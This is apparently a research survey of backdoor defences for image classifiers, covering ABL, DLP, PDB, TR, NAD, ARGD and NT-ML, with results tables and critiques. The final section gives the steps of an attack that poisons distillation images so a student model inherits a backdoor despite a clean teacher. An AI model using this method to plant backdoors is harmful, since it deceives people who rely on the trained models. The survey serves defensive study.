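Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL cut the average attack success rate from 97.73% to 7.69%. Clean accuracy averaged 84.76%, compared with 89.12% for an undefended network trained on clean data. The success rate remained highest for an attack that combines features of existing classes (29.81%), the input-aware attack (18.46%) and Blended (16.23%). The network had learned the last two triggers within two passes, but ABL nearly eliminated the three attacks that took longer to learn, so learning speed alone doesn't determine how well the method works. Li and colleagues suspect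 that Blended is difficult because its trigger mixes with the picture and resembles patterns in clean images.

Unlearning can also repair a trained model. Li and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to recover trigger patterns from 500 clean images, then raised the model's loss on images with those patterns. This reduced the success rate of the BadNets attack from 100% to 0.12%.

### How DLP changes the filter and the order

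Ying and Wu (2023), in *DLP*, saw two weaknesses in ABL. They considered its filter too inaccurate, and they objected that unlearning at the end lowers accuracy when no later stage can restore it. *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game* (2023) makes the second complaint about defences with a separate erasing stage in general. DLP uses a different filter and moves unlearning to the middle:

1. Train the network on all images with their labels for ten passes.
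2. Treat the 1% of images with the most confident predictions as poisoned, and raise the loss on them for 20 passes.
3. Treat the 1% with the least certain predictions as clean, drop all other labels, and continue with semi-supervised learning.

To measure certainty, the filter uses the Shannon entropy of the network's prediction. If $p_k(x)$ is the probability of class $k$ for image $x$ and there are $C$ classes,

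$$H(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{C} p_k(x)\log_2 p_k(x)$$

Suppose a ten-class network gives one class a probability of 0.99 for one image and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over the other nine. The first class contributes about 0.014 bits and the other nine about 0.098 together, so the entropy is about 0.11 bits. For a second image, the network is completely uncertain and gives every class 0.1, so the entropy is $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. DLP places the first image near the top of its list of suspects and the second among the images whose labels it treats as reliable.

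The idea comes from active learning, where the task is to choose which unlabelled images a person should label. These are usually the images that are hardest for a network to classify. In DLP the images already have labels, and the task is to choose which labels to trust.

The paper is unclear about how DLP selects the trusted images. For a dataset of $n$ images and a filtering rate $\gamma$ (here the share of images selected, not ABL's loss threshold), Ying and Wu write that DLP takes the last $n\times\gamma$ "from each class". On CIFAR-10 that would be 500 per class, or 5,000 in total. However, the formula for the third stage divides by $n\times\gamma$, as if there were 500 in total, and they describe a filtering rate of 0.1% as using only 50 images. Taking 50 images per class would fit both the total of 500 and their wish for variety. Choosing the 500 most uncertain images regardless of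 class could leave some classes with few labels or none.

The unlearning stage also differs from ABL's. DLP raises the loss on the suspected images without training on the rest at the same time, so nothing in this stage protects normal performance, and the third stage has to restore it.

For that stage, Ying and Wu use FixMatch, a semi-supervised method that makes a slightly altered and a heavily altered copy of each unlabelled image. If the network is confident about the first copy, FixMatch uses its prediction as a provisional label and trains the network to give the same answer for the second. Ying and Wu argue that this should not restore the backdoor because heavy alterations destroy the trigger and the poisoned images no longer have false labels. The second reason depends on the unlearning stage having removed the backdoor. A network that still responded to the trigger would confidently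 predict the target class for poisoned images, and FixMatch would turn those predictions into new false labels.

### Results and the order of the stages

Ying and Wu tested DLP on WideResNet-16-1, a small network that Li and colleagues had also used. The table gives its results at each of the three stages on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning. Stage 1 is ordinary training, stage 2 is unlearning and stage 3 is semi-supervised training.

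| Attack | Clean accuracy, stage 1 (%) | Clean accuracy, stage 2 (%) | Clean accuracy, stage 3 (%) | Attack success, stage 1 (%) | Attack success, stage 2 (%) | Attack success, stage 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 75.54 | 61.16 | 93.08 | 99.96 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| TrojanNN | 77.87 | 65.11 | 92.19 | 99.78 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Blended | 71.81 | 45.93 | 91.93 | 99.99 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Label-consistent | 74.36 | 70.99 | 92.04 | 99.86 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
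| SIG | 69.04 | 52.04 | 92.98 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

After ten passes, the network has learned the backdoor almost perfectly but is still weak at the normal task. Unlearning then removes nearly all of the attack's effect. It also lowers accuracy by 14 points with BadNets and 26 with Blended, though Ying and Wu describe the effect on accuracy as slight. They suspect that Blended and SIG cause larger losses because their triggers cover the whole picture, so the network unlearns ordinary features along with the trigger.

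Without the unlearning stage, DLP hardly reduced the attack success rate, as one would expect if FixMatch preserves whatever the network has already learned. Without the semi-supervised stage, accuracy stayed low. Moving unlearning to the end, as in ABL, still stopped the attack but lowered accuracy again after it had peaked.

The next table compares DLP with ABL and with adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which repairs models after training. The last column is the average over the five attacks.

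| Defence | BadNets success (%) | TrojanNN success (%) | Blended success (%) | Label-consistent success (%) | SIG success (%) | Average clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.46 | 99.88 | 89.12 |
| ABL | 4.13 | 4.41 | 16.37 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 88.05 |
| ANP | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 4.12 | 0.87 | 91.12 |
| DLP | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 92.44 |

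DLP clearly outperforms ABL against the Blended attack and in accuracy. It outperforms ANP only slightly, but unlike ANP, it doesn't need any clean images.

DLP's accuracy is surprisingly high. When it trusts only 500 labels, 1% of the total, its network reaches 93.08%, even though those labels belong to the images it found hardest. Ying and Wu measured 93.31% for the same architecture trained normally on clean data, but Li and colleagues got 89.12% and Zhu and colleagues 91.19%. Differences in training could explain part of this, and FixMatch is designed to learn well from few labels. An independent test would help, but Zhu and colleagues did not include DLP among the ten earlier defences they compared in 2026.

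A network with 93% accuracy would mistakenly put roughly 0.8% of images from other classes in the target class if its errors were spread evenly. DLP's attack success rates are all lower than that. The network may have learned to avoid the target class when the trigger is present, since raising the loss on triggered images trains it to do so. Ying and Wu define a clean model as one that gives the correct answer with or without the trigger, but they don't report the network's accuracy on triggered images. They also don't report a retraining test like the one Min and colleagues used to find dormant backdoors.

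Their evidence for the filter is also less direct than it seems. They found entropy more accurate than a filter based on training loss, activation clustering and one other detection method. But they describe the loss-based filter as a classical active-learning method and don't say whether it included ABL's threshold. Li and colleagues had already shown that accuracy depends heavily on that threshold, at least for BadNets.

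### Why DLP suspects the images that DBD trusts

DLP treats the easiest images as poisoned, whereas DBD treats images with a low loss as clean. These rules do not conflict because they apply to different networks.

Suppose a picture of a frog has a trigger and the false label "aeroplane". DLP's network has trained on all the labels for ten passes and has learned the trigger, so it confidently predicts "aeroplane". DLP flags the image as suspicious because this prediction has low entropy. In DBD, the defence by Huang and colleagues, the backbone is trained without labels and still places the picture among frogs, so the false label has a high loss and DBD drops the label.

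If the two defences swapped networks, both would fail. DBD treats the images with the lowest loss as the most trustworthy, and in DLP's network those would be the poisoned ones. DLP's entropy measure would be of little use in DBD's network, which could be equally confident that a clean frog and a poisoned frog are frogs.

Gao and colleagues describe training defences as ways of splitting a dataset into a clean pool and a polluted pool. DLP draws these pools from only the two ends of its ranking and treats the remaining 98% of the images as unlabelled, so it can tolerate many errors in the middle but not at the ends. Errors at the uncertain end are especially dangerous because DLP keeps the labels of the images there.

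### Few poisoned images, many targets and slow triggers

Ying and Wu tested DLP at poisoning rates from 10% to 50%, apparently with BadNets only. When the filter selected 1% of the images, the attack success rate rose from 0.24% at 10% poisoning to 3.68% at 50%. Selecting 5% or 10% of the images instead made little difference. When the filter selected 0.1%, or 50 images, the attack success rate was 34.26% at 10% poisoning and 79.23% at 50%.

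Attackers often poison far less than 10% of the training images. At a rate of 0.1%, CIFAR-10 contains 50 poisoned images. DLP would still unlearn 500, so at least 450 of them would be clean. This would probably not ruin the final accuracy, because DLP still reached 93.01% when it unlearned 500 clean images from a dataset with no poison. But the backdoor could survive. Networks learn a trigger more slowly when fewer images carry it, so the poisoned images may no longer be the ones they predict most confidently, and the filter could miss them.

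Low poisoning rates matter in practice, since Li and colleagues found that four of six attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded nearly every time at 0.5%. Some evidence supports ABL at 1% poisoning, where it reduced the success rate of BadNets to 3.01% and that of the input-aware attack to 13.36%. At 1% poisoning, a perfect filter could still fill its quota of 500 with poisoned images.

DLP also depends on the attack having a single target class. Ying and Wu acknowledge that it can hardly stop attacks with several targets, because these don't produce the difference in learning speed. In the version of BadNets that raises every digit's label by one, for example, the network can't learn the backdoor much earlier than it learns to recognise digits. This limitation weakens their claim that DLP makes no assumptions about the attack.

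If the network learns a trigger slowly, DLP could make a worse error than missing some poisoned images. Suppose that after ten passes the network gives similar probabilities to "frog" and "aeroplane" for a poisoned frog. The prediction then has high entropy, so DLP may accept the image's false label and keep it for the stage that trains the final network.

Li and colleagues mentioned attacks that keep the loss on poisoned images high, but left them to future work because they knew of no way to design one without controlling training. Zhu and colleagues later tested a related attack on their own defence, TR, which also relies on early learning. The attacker trains a separate network and alters each poisoned image slightly to make that network's prediction as uncertain as possible. DLP ranks images by this same uncertainty, but Zhu and colleagues did not test the attack on DLP. The attack succeeded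 99.99% of the time without a defence and 0% with TR. They conclude that the altered images lose their effect on a newly trained network. The same problem limited the adaptive attacks on DBD and ASD.

Other evidence shows that ABL is less reliable than its first results suggested. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, Zhu and colleagues measured attack success rates after ABL of 94.21% for the input-aware attack and 62.45% for PCBA, a clean-label attack from 2025. On traffic signs, SIG succeeded 100% of the time, where Li and colleagues had reported 5.13% with the same type of network. ABL's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 was also lower, at 70.35% compared with 88.41% in the original experiments. Zhu and colleagues have an interest in showing that their own method is better, but gaps this large suggest that ABL is sensitive to how it is run.

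### Defensive backdoors

If poisoned images are hard to identify, a defender can try to train a useful network without identifying them. *Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor* (Wei, Zha and Wu, 2024) does this with PDB, a defence that adds a second backdoor meant to overpower the attacker's. An earlier method, NAB, also used a defensive trigger but first had to detect and relabel suspicious images, which PDB does not need to do.

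The defender needs a small set of clean images and chooses a trigger of their own. They add it to the clean images and shift each label by one place:

$$h(y) = (y+1) \bmod K, \qquad h^{-1}(y) = (y-1) \bmod K$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes. CIFAR-10 numbers its classes from 0, with "frog" as 6 and "horse" as 7, so the network learns to classify a frog with the defensive trigger as "horse". The defender trains the network on these images together with the suspect dataset. During use, software adds the defensive trigger to every incoming image and shifts the predicted class back, turning "horse" into "frog".

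If a frog also carries the attacker's trigger, the two backdoors compete. Wei and colleagues strengthen the defensive backdoor with a large trigger, extra weight in the loss and altered copies of the defensive images. The defensive trigger's pixels also take values outside the normal range for images, so an attacker cannot reproduce it in an ordinary picture.

A low attack success rate is weaker evidence for PDB than for other defences. Suppose the attacker's target is "aeroplane", class 0, and the attacker's backdoor overrides the defensive one. The software then shifts the answer back one class, to class 9, "truck". The picture is still misclassified, but the result doesn't count as a successful attack. Only the accuracy on triggered images would show that the defensive backdoor had overridden the attacker's. An attacker who guessed the mapping could also target "automobile", one class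 higher, so that the shift produces "aeroplane".

The attacker's backdoor also remains in the weights, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it still works when the defensive trigger is absent. PDB therefore suits a company that runs its own classifier, but a developer who downloaded the weights without the surrounding software would get a backdoored model.

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* groups PDB and ABL with confusion training because all three assume a defender with more control than usual. Confusion training adds clean images with random labels, which stop the network from learning the ordinary classes. The link between trigger and target survives because none of the added images contain the trigger. Any training image whose label the network still predicts is then suspect. Confusion training deliberately creates the gap between the ordinary task and the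 backdoor task, whereas ABL and DLP rely on a gap that appears early in training.

### Other successors up to 2026

Several later defences still rely on early learning. CBD trains a backdoored network for a few passes, then uses it to adjust the weight of each image when training a second network. V&B also starts with a backdoored network and uses it to find suspicious images. ESTI, from 2025, splits the dataset and tries to confine the backdoor to a trap. TR, the 2026 defence by Zhu and colleagues, uses a side branch.

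The table shows some of the results on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 10% poisoning. The averages cover ten attacks. Narcissus is a clean-label attack from 2023.

| Defence | Input-aware success (%) | WaNet success (%) | SIG success (%) | Narcissus success (%) | Average attack success (%) | Average clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.18 | 95.84 | 64.79 | 99.36 | 94.54 | 94.50 |
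| ABL | 94.21 | 19.93 | 5.61 | 41.73 | 28.22 | 83.65 |
| CBD | 33.84 | 79.71 | 16.71 | 24.83 | 34.73 | 84.67 |
| V&B | 1.13 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 25.62 | 4.32 | 92.92 |
| PDB | 2.27 | 1.90 | 0.68 | 1.85 | 1.50 | 81.70 |
| ESTI | 0.00 | 1.96 | 92.32 | 0.00 | 11.82 | 91.22 |
| TR | 0.76 | 1.86 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 93.44 |

PDB keeps the success rate of every attack in the table low but loses nearly 13 points of accuracy, even when it is given 10% of the training data as clean images. The loss was only about two points with a closely related network, PreActResNet-18, so it may depend on the settings. ESTI stops most attacks completely but fails almost completely against SIG, so its average result is a poor guide to how well it would stop a new attack.

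In TR, Zhu and colleagues compared the training signals reaching the two branches. At the start, the signals were equally strong for clean and poisoned images. Within six passes, the signal from poisoned images was more than 20 times as strong in the small side branch as in the main one for BadNets, and over 1,000 times as strong for SIG. The ratio for clean images stayed near 1. The difference fades if ordinary training continues, because the main branch also learns the backdoor.

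TR uses entropy to prevent the side branch from keeping ordinary images to itself. If $H_m$ and $H_s$ are the entropies of the main and side branches for an image, the main branch's share of the final prediction is

$$w_m = \frac{H_m}{H_m + H_s}$$

If the side branch is confident (entropy 0.1) and the main branch is not (entropy 2), the main branch gets a weight of about 0.95. This weight lets the main branch learn easy clean images that the side branch learned first. It would also let the main branch learn the poisoned images, so TR depends on the penalties that keep the two branches apart. Removing those penalties raised the average attack success rate over five attacks from 0.48% to 90.79%.

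That result also depends on the size of the side branch. In tests with WideResNet-16-1, a branch with two blocks of layers reduced the WaNet success rate to 1.33%, but one block left it at 81.71% and three at 80.41%. The input-aware attack showed a similar pattern. Zhu and colleagues suggest starting with a size that matches the main network and adjusting it for new attacks. However, a defender who has never seen the trigger cannot measure the attack success rate to guide that adjustment.

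TR adds little computation. In the same tests, ordinary training took 1,052 seconds, TR 1,332, PDB 3,360 and DBD 13,691. Li and colleagues found that ABL's isolation step added less than 10% to training time on CIFAR-10. Ying and Wu give no times for DLP, although they criticise repairing finished models because it wastes the resources already used to train them.

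## Neural attention distillation and behaviour alignment

Unlike DBD and DLP, neural attention distillation (NAD) repairs a model that has already been trained. The defender needs the model's weights and a small set of clean, labelled images. NAD builds on plain fine-tuning, which weakens many backdoors but often leaves them partly working. *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) used the fine-tuned model as a teacher instead of as the final product.

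### Attention maps and the NAD loss

NAD has two steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the suspect model on the clean images. This copy is the teacher, and its weights stay fixed from then on.
2. Train the original suspect model, the student, on the same images, so that it labels them correctly and its attention maps match the teacher's.

An attention map shows where in the picture a layer responds most strongly. A layer's output has $C$ channels, and each channel $F_i$ records one feature's activity at every position on a grid. The map squares these activities and adds them up over the channels:

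$$A(F) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} |F_i|^2$$

The result is one number per position, whichever features were active there. NAD scales each map to length 1 and measures the distance between the teacher's map and the student's:

$$L_{\text{NAD}} = \left\| \frac{A(F_T)}{\|A(F_T)\|_2} - \frac{A(F_S)}{\|A(F_S)\|_2} \right\|_2$$

The student then minimises the ordinary loss on the labels plus $\beta$ times the sum of these distances over several layers. Most of the experiments use WideResNet-16-1, which has three groups of layers, and NAD compares the maps after each group.

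Take a grid with four positions and a layer with three channels. Suppose the teacher's activities are (1, 1, 1) at the first position, (2, 0, 0) at the second and zero at the other two. Squaring and adding gives the map (3, 4, 0, 0). Its length is $\sqrt{9+16}=5$, so the normalised map is (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0). If the student responds only at the fourth position, where the trigger is, its normalised map is (0, 0, 0, 1), however strong the response. The distance between the two is

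$$\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.8^2 + 0^2 + 1^2} = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$$

No two maps can be further apart, because their entries are never negative.

Squaring gives more weight to strong activity. Without it, the teacher's map would have been (3, 2, 0, 0), with its peak at the first position instead of the second. In a test against BadNets, squared maps left an attack success rate of 4.21% after five passes through the data, compared with 6.89% for unsquared maps.

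### Why clean images can weaken the backdoor

The student in this example responds to a trigger, but NAD's training images don't contain one. Both models started from the same weights, so the student's attention map on a clean image may already look much like the teacher's. It is then unclear what the attention loss would correct.

Li and colleagues answer that fine-tuning has already weakened the teacher's response to the trigger, and that an attention map includes every neuron, including the backdoor neurons. Matching the maps would therefore adjust the backdoor neurons even if clean images don't activate them. This last claim is hard to reconcile with the formula, because the derivative of $F_i^2$ is $2F_i$ and a channel with no activity therefore gets no correction through the map. The explanation can hold only for backdoor neurons that clean images activate at least weakly.

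Combining the channels clearly matters. When Li and colleagues instead matched the raw activity channel by channel, the BadNets attack still succeeded 98.44% of the time, whereas fine-tuning alone had reduced its success rate to 17.18%. A student can thus learn from a cleaner teacher on clean images and keep almost its entire backdoor.

Other parts of the training probably help remove the backdoor. Li and colleagues shifted the images at random, which leaves black edges, and blanked out squares with Cutout. They suggest that the black edges may resemble the black-and-white BadNets trigger. If so, the network would train on something like the trigger with correct labels and partly unlearn the backdoor. This can't account for the whole effect, because Cutout without NAD left an average attack success rate of 59.80% over six attacks.

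NAD also disrupts the network heavily at first. In one BadNets run, clean accuracy fell from 85.86% to 47.25% during the first pass, while the attack success rate fell from 100% to 1.36%. By the fifth pass, clean accuracy had recovered to 81.55%, and the attack success rate was 4.21%. This early drop in accuracy may help remove the backdoor, as deliberate forgetting does in SEAM.

### A teacher that keeps part of the backdoor

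The fine-tuned teacher usually keeps part of the backdoor. In Li and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning alone left an average attack success rate of 37.36%, while NAD's students averaged 7.22%. Li and colleagues think the effect of fine-tuning accumulates, because the student trains on clean images while also matching a teacher that has already done so.

Too much training can bring the backdoor back. When Li and colleagues trained for 20 passes, the student began to copy what remained of the teacher's backdoor. They recommend stopping once accuracy on held-out clean images levels off, for example after five passes. This works only if accuracy levels off before the backdoor returns, because accuracy on clean images doesn't show when that happens. Repeating the whole distillation five times didn't help, and in some cases it raised the attack success rate by about two percentage points.

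A defender can avoid an inherited backdoor by training a new teacher from scratch on the clean images, but this teacher is less accurate because it learns from so little data. With 5% of CIFAR-10, or 2,500 images, teachers of five designs were only 61% to 65% accurate. Their students still had attack success rates below 5% against BadNets, but had clean accuracy between 74.53% and 79.07%, compared with 81.17% for a student with a fine-tuned teacher.

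### NAD's results in the original tests

Li and colleagues gave each defence in the next table 5% of the clean training data. They tested the Reflection attack on traffic signs and the other attacks on CIFAR-10. Mode connectivity repair (MCR) trains a path of weights between two networks and uses a network from partway along it.

| Attack | No defence, attack success (%) | Fine-tuning (%) | Fine-pruning (%) | MCR (%) | NAD (%) |
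|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.00 | 17.18 | 99.73 | 4.65 | 4.77 |
| TrojanNN | 100.00 | 71.76 | 41.00 | 41.25 | 19.63 |
| Blended | 99.97 | 36.60 | 93.62 | 64.33 | 4.04 |
| Label-consistent | 99.21 | 75.08 | 29.88 | 32.95 | 9.18 |
| SIG | 99.91 | 9.18 | 74.26 | 1.62 | 2.52 |
| Reflection | 95.16 | 14.38 | 63.49 | 8.76 | 3.18 |
| Average | 99.04 | 37.36 | 67.00 | 25.59 | 7.22 |

NAD lowered average clean accuracy from 83.50% to 80.83%, about as much as the other methods did. It needs a reasonable amount of data, since the average attack success rate was 35.93% when it used only 1% of the training images.

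These results also depend on $\beta$, the weight of the attention loss, which Li and colleagues set separately for each attack. A real defender who doesn't know the attack would find $\beta$ harder to choose and would have to follow their general advice to raise it until clean accuracy drops too far. At $\beta = 50{,}000$, the network lost more than half its accuracy.

"Neural Attention Distillation: Erasing Backdoor Triggers from Deep Neural Networks" tests an adaptive attack that moves the BadNets patch from the corner to the centre of the image. Most CIFAR-10 objects are in the centre, so a trigger there shifts the attention map less. The attack succeeded 90.77% of the time after fine-tuning and 5.83% after neural attention distillation (NAD). This is a mild test because the attacker only moved the patch and did not optimise it against NAD.

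### NAD in other researchers' tests

Later comparisons found a much smaller gap between NAD and plain fine-tuning. Two come from researchers testing their own distillation defences: Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, and Huo and Wolter (2025), in *NT-ML*. All the results below are averages over six attacks, with 5% clean data.

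| Tests | Fine-tuning, attack success (%) | NAD, attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs | 37.36 | 7.22 |
| Xia and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 6.29 | 5.70 |
| Huo and Wolter, CIFAR-10 | 13.19 | 11.97 |
| Huo and Wolter, traffic signs | 30.51 | 25.06 |

The fine-tuning figure for traffic signs is the average of Huo and Wolter's six individual results, because their printed average, 35.05%, doesn't match them. Xia and colleagues fine-tuned NAD's teacher for ten more passes through the clean data. This was almost as effective as distillation, so some of NAD's original advantage may have come from comparing it with weaker fine-tuning.

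The next table shows how much NAD's results vary with the attack and the experiment. The first row has two figures for the label-consistent attack, one for each of two strengths of adversarial perturbation.

| Tests of NAD | BadNets (%) | Blended (%) | WaNet (%) | Label-consistent (%) | TrojanNN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1.20 | 1.51 | 9.49 | 3.95 and 6.54 | – |
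| Huang and colleagues, ImageNet subset | 5.81 | 8.15 | 31.43 | – | – |
| Ying and Wu, CIFAR-10 | 1.99 | 1.75 | – | 18.71 | 15.99 |
| Ying and Wu, ImageNet subset | 6.03 | 27.76 | – | – | 16.24 |
| Huo and Wolter, CIFAR-10 | 3.74 | – | 0.94 | 44.86 | – |
| Huo and Wolter, traffic signs | 12.74 | – | 18.02 | 11.87 | – |

NAD does well against BadNets on CIFAR-10 in every study, but its results against the label-consistent attack range from 3.95% to 44.86%. Differences in attack strength may explain much of this range, since Huo and Wolter poisoned 80% of the target class while Huang and colleagues poisoned 25%.

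Huang and colleagues searched for NAD's best settings in each case, so the 31.43% for WaNet is the best result from that search. A defender without the trigger could not run the same search. NAD also lowered accuracy more on their ImageNet subset than on CIFAR-10. On the subset, for example, it reduced accuracy from 82.07% to 70.88% after the Blended attack.

Huo and Wolter also measure the share of triggered images that the repaired model classifies correctly, which most studies omit. For the Reflection attack on CIFAR-10, NAD reduced the attack success rate to 4.24%, but the model correctly classified only 41.53% of the triggered images. The reflection makes the images harder to recognise, so the backdoor doesn't cause all of these mistakes. Against WaNet, which distorts images only slightly, the repaired model classified 85.15% of triggered images correctly.

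### ARGD and relations between layers

NAD compares each of the student's attention maps with the teacher's map at the same depth. Attention relation graph distillation (ARGD), the method that Xia and colleagues propose, also compares how the maps at different depths relate to each other. It treats the maps as the points of a graph and draws a line between every two of them. If $T^i$ and $T^j$ are a model's maps at depths $i$ and $j$, resized to the same grid, the value of the line between them is

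$$E^{ij} = \|T^i - T^j\|_2$$

The edge loss then penalises differences between the teacher's values and the student's, averaged over all pairs of maps:

$$L_{\text{edge}} = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(E^{ij}_{\text{teacher}} - E^{ij}_{\text{student}}\big)^2$$

Here $k$ is the number of maps. WideResNet-16-1 has three, so there are three lines between them. For one picture with the BadNets trigger, Xia and colleagues report that the teacher's value was 0.890 for the line between the first and second maps and 0.873 for the line between the second and third. The same two values were 0.984 and 0.734 for a student trained with NAD, and 0.913 and 0.794 for one trained with ARGD. The ARGD student was closer to the teacher on both of these lines, differing by 0.023 and 0.079, while the NAD student differed by 0.094 and 0.139.

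ARGD uses two further losses. The node loss is essentially NAD's loss, and the embedding loss compares each student map with all the teacher's maps, using learned weights that favour the most closely related ones. Xia and colleagues added the losses one at a time to measure their effect on CIFAR-10.

| Version | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 6.29 | 79.31 |
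| With node loss (NAD) | 5.70 | 79.04 |
| With node and edge losses | 3.03 | 79.88 |
| With all three (ARGD) | 2.41 | 80.38 |

The edge loss brings the largest improvement. The remaining 2.41% may be mostly ordinary error, since the repaired network is only about 80% accurate.

Xia and colleagues report that ARGD reduces the attack success rate by up to 94.85% compared with NAD. This is a relative reduction for the Blended attack, where the rate was 2.33% after NAD and 0.12% after ARGD, a difference of about two percentage points. ARGD's advantage is clearer when clean data is scarce. With 1% of the training images, the attack success rate was 3.58% and clean accuracy was 76.57% after ARGD, compared with 6.38% and 64.06% after NAD.

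These tests started from weaker attacks than Li and colleagues used. The label-consistent attack, for example, succeeded only 45.94% of the time before any repair. ARGD also uses a fine-tuned copy of the suspect model as its teacher, so matching the teacher more closely helps only if fine-tuning has removed most of the backdoor.

SAGE, a later method that Huo and Wolter describe, takes its guidance from the suspect model itself. It aligns the attention maps of the deep layers with those of the shallow ones. The reasoning is that deep layers pick up fine details such as a subtle trigger.

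### Distillation without labels

NAD and ARGD need clean, correctly labelled images. In *Removing Backdoor Behaviors with Unlabeled Data*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2023) argue that a defender may need neither labels nor images from the original task. Their method resets some of the suspect network's weights, varying the amount by layer, then uses distillation to restore the network's normal performance.

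This method resets weights, which is a more direct way to remove a backdoor than matching attention maps. A reset weight loses what it learned about both the trigger and ordinary images. Distillation on images without the trigger can then teach the network to recognise ordinary objects again without giving it examples of the backdoor. Deciding how much to reset is difficult because resetting too little could leave the backdoor working, and too much could make the network hard to restore without labels.

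*Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022), a longer account of the approach, covers six attacks on CIFAR-10 and the GTSRB traffic-sign dataset and reports successful defence with negligible loss of clean accuracy. Pang and colleagues describe the results as comparable to those of six defences that use labelled data, even when their method used only images unrelated to the original task. This would help someone who downloads a model without any of its training data.

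### NT-ML and Neural Behavioral Alignment

Huo and Wolter based their NT-ML defence on the observation that a backdoored network often ranks the correct class second when it misclassifies a triggered image. In their BadNets model, the correct class was among the top two for more than 80% of poisoned images.

A first network is trained on the poisoned dataset in the ordinary way. A second network then learns from the first one's predictions, with each image's labelled class removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose an image of a dog with the trigger is falsely labelled "truck", and the first network gives "truck" a probability of 0.97, "dog" 0.02 and all other classes 0.01 together. Removing "truck" and rescaling the rest raises the probability of "dog" to about 0.67, so the second network learns mainly that the picture shows a dog.

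This step alone only reduced the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 94.43% to 78.31%, so Huo and Wolter add a stage in which the two networks learn from each other on a small set of clean images. The second network learns to match the first network's predictions, which are more accurate on clean images, while the first learns to match the second's internal features, which the backdoor affects less.

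After NT-ML was applied with 5% clean data, the attack success rate averaged 3.30% on CIFAR-10 and 3.79% on traffic signs. The highest rate on CIFAR-10 was 8.96%, for the clean-label attack Narcissus. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.12% to 88.02%, and the repaired network correctly classified 74.34% of triggered images, compared with 65.62% for NAD. These results come from the developers' own tests. NT-ML requires the poisoned dataset and control of training, whereas NAD needs only the finished model and clean images.

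Neural Behavioral Alignment (NBA), a 2023 defence from the group that developed DLP, is also a distillation method, according to a secondary source. NBA was not among the five defences that Huo and Wolter compared with NT-ML, so their tests provide no independent evidence of how well it works.

### Backdoors passed on by distillation

Distillation can also spread a backdoor. According to earlier work cited in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a backdoored teacher can pass its backdoor to a student even when the distillation uses none of the original training data. The paper's own experiments show that a student can acquire a backdoor while learning from a clean teacher if an attacker has poisoned the images used for distillation.

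A clean teacher usually protects the student from ordinary poisoning. The student minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,L\big(f_S(x),\,y\big) + \lambda\, D\big(f_S(x),\,f_T(x)\big)$$

where $D$ measures how far the student's predictions $f_S(x)$ differ from the teacher's $f_T(x)$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the student relies on the teacher instead of the label $y$. If the attacker adds a white patch to a deer and labels it "frog", the teacher still predicts "deer" and so works against the false label. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of such an attack fell from almost 100% at $\lambda=0$ to almost zero at $\lambda=1$.

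Ma and colleagues get round this protection by making the teacher wrong as well:

1. Add a small adversarial perturbation to a picture of a deer, so that the clean teacher classifies it as a frog.
2. Add the white patch and check that the teacher's answer is still "frog".
3. Put the picture into the distillation dataset with the label "frog".

The teacher's prediction now matches the label, and the student learns to associate the patch with frogs. The attacker then needs only the patch to activate the backdoor. The next table gives the share of deer pictures, unaltered except for the patch, that the student classified as frogs. PGD computes the perturbation in many small steps, FGSM computes it in one, and CW keeps it as small as possible.

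| How the attacker altered the images | Attack success, $\lambda=0.5$ (%) | Attack success, $\lambda=1$ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 4 | 3 |
| PGD | 99 | 99 |
| FGSM | 68 | 24 |
| CW | 13 | 6 |

At $\lambda=1$ the student ignores the labels, so the PGD result shows that removing labels from the distillation data doesn't stop this attack. Ma and colleagues suggest that FGSM and CW do worse because the teacher's wrong answers are less stable or because the student learns the perturbation instead of the patch. With PGD, clean accuracy didn't reveal the attack, since it was 79% at $\lambda=0.5$, compared with 74% for a student trained on clean data.

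Making the student smaller didn't help either. The attack success rate stayed at 99% or above as Ma and colleagues reduced the student from about 11 million weights to 3 million.

They also tested the attack on ten ImageNet classes, using a generative model to produce pictures that look like chihuahuas to people but that the teacher classifies as Egyptian cats. At $\lambda=0.5$, the patch made the student classify chihuahuas as Egyptian cats 94% of the time, compared with 7% for a student trained on clean images. When the student was DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, the attack succeeded 98% of the time, but the same model trained on clean images also made this mistake 39% of the time, so the poisoning accounts for at most 59 percentage points.

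Ma and colleagues' poisoning rates refer only to the source class. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, the rate was 100%, or one poisoned image for each of the 5,000 deer images. These would make up about 9% of the enlarged dataset. At a rate of 10%, which corresponds to 1% of the whole dataset, the attack still succeeded about 75% of the time.

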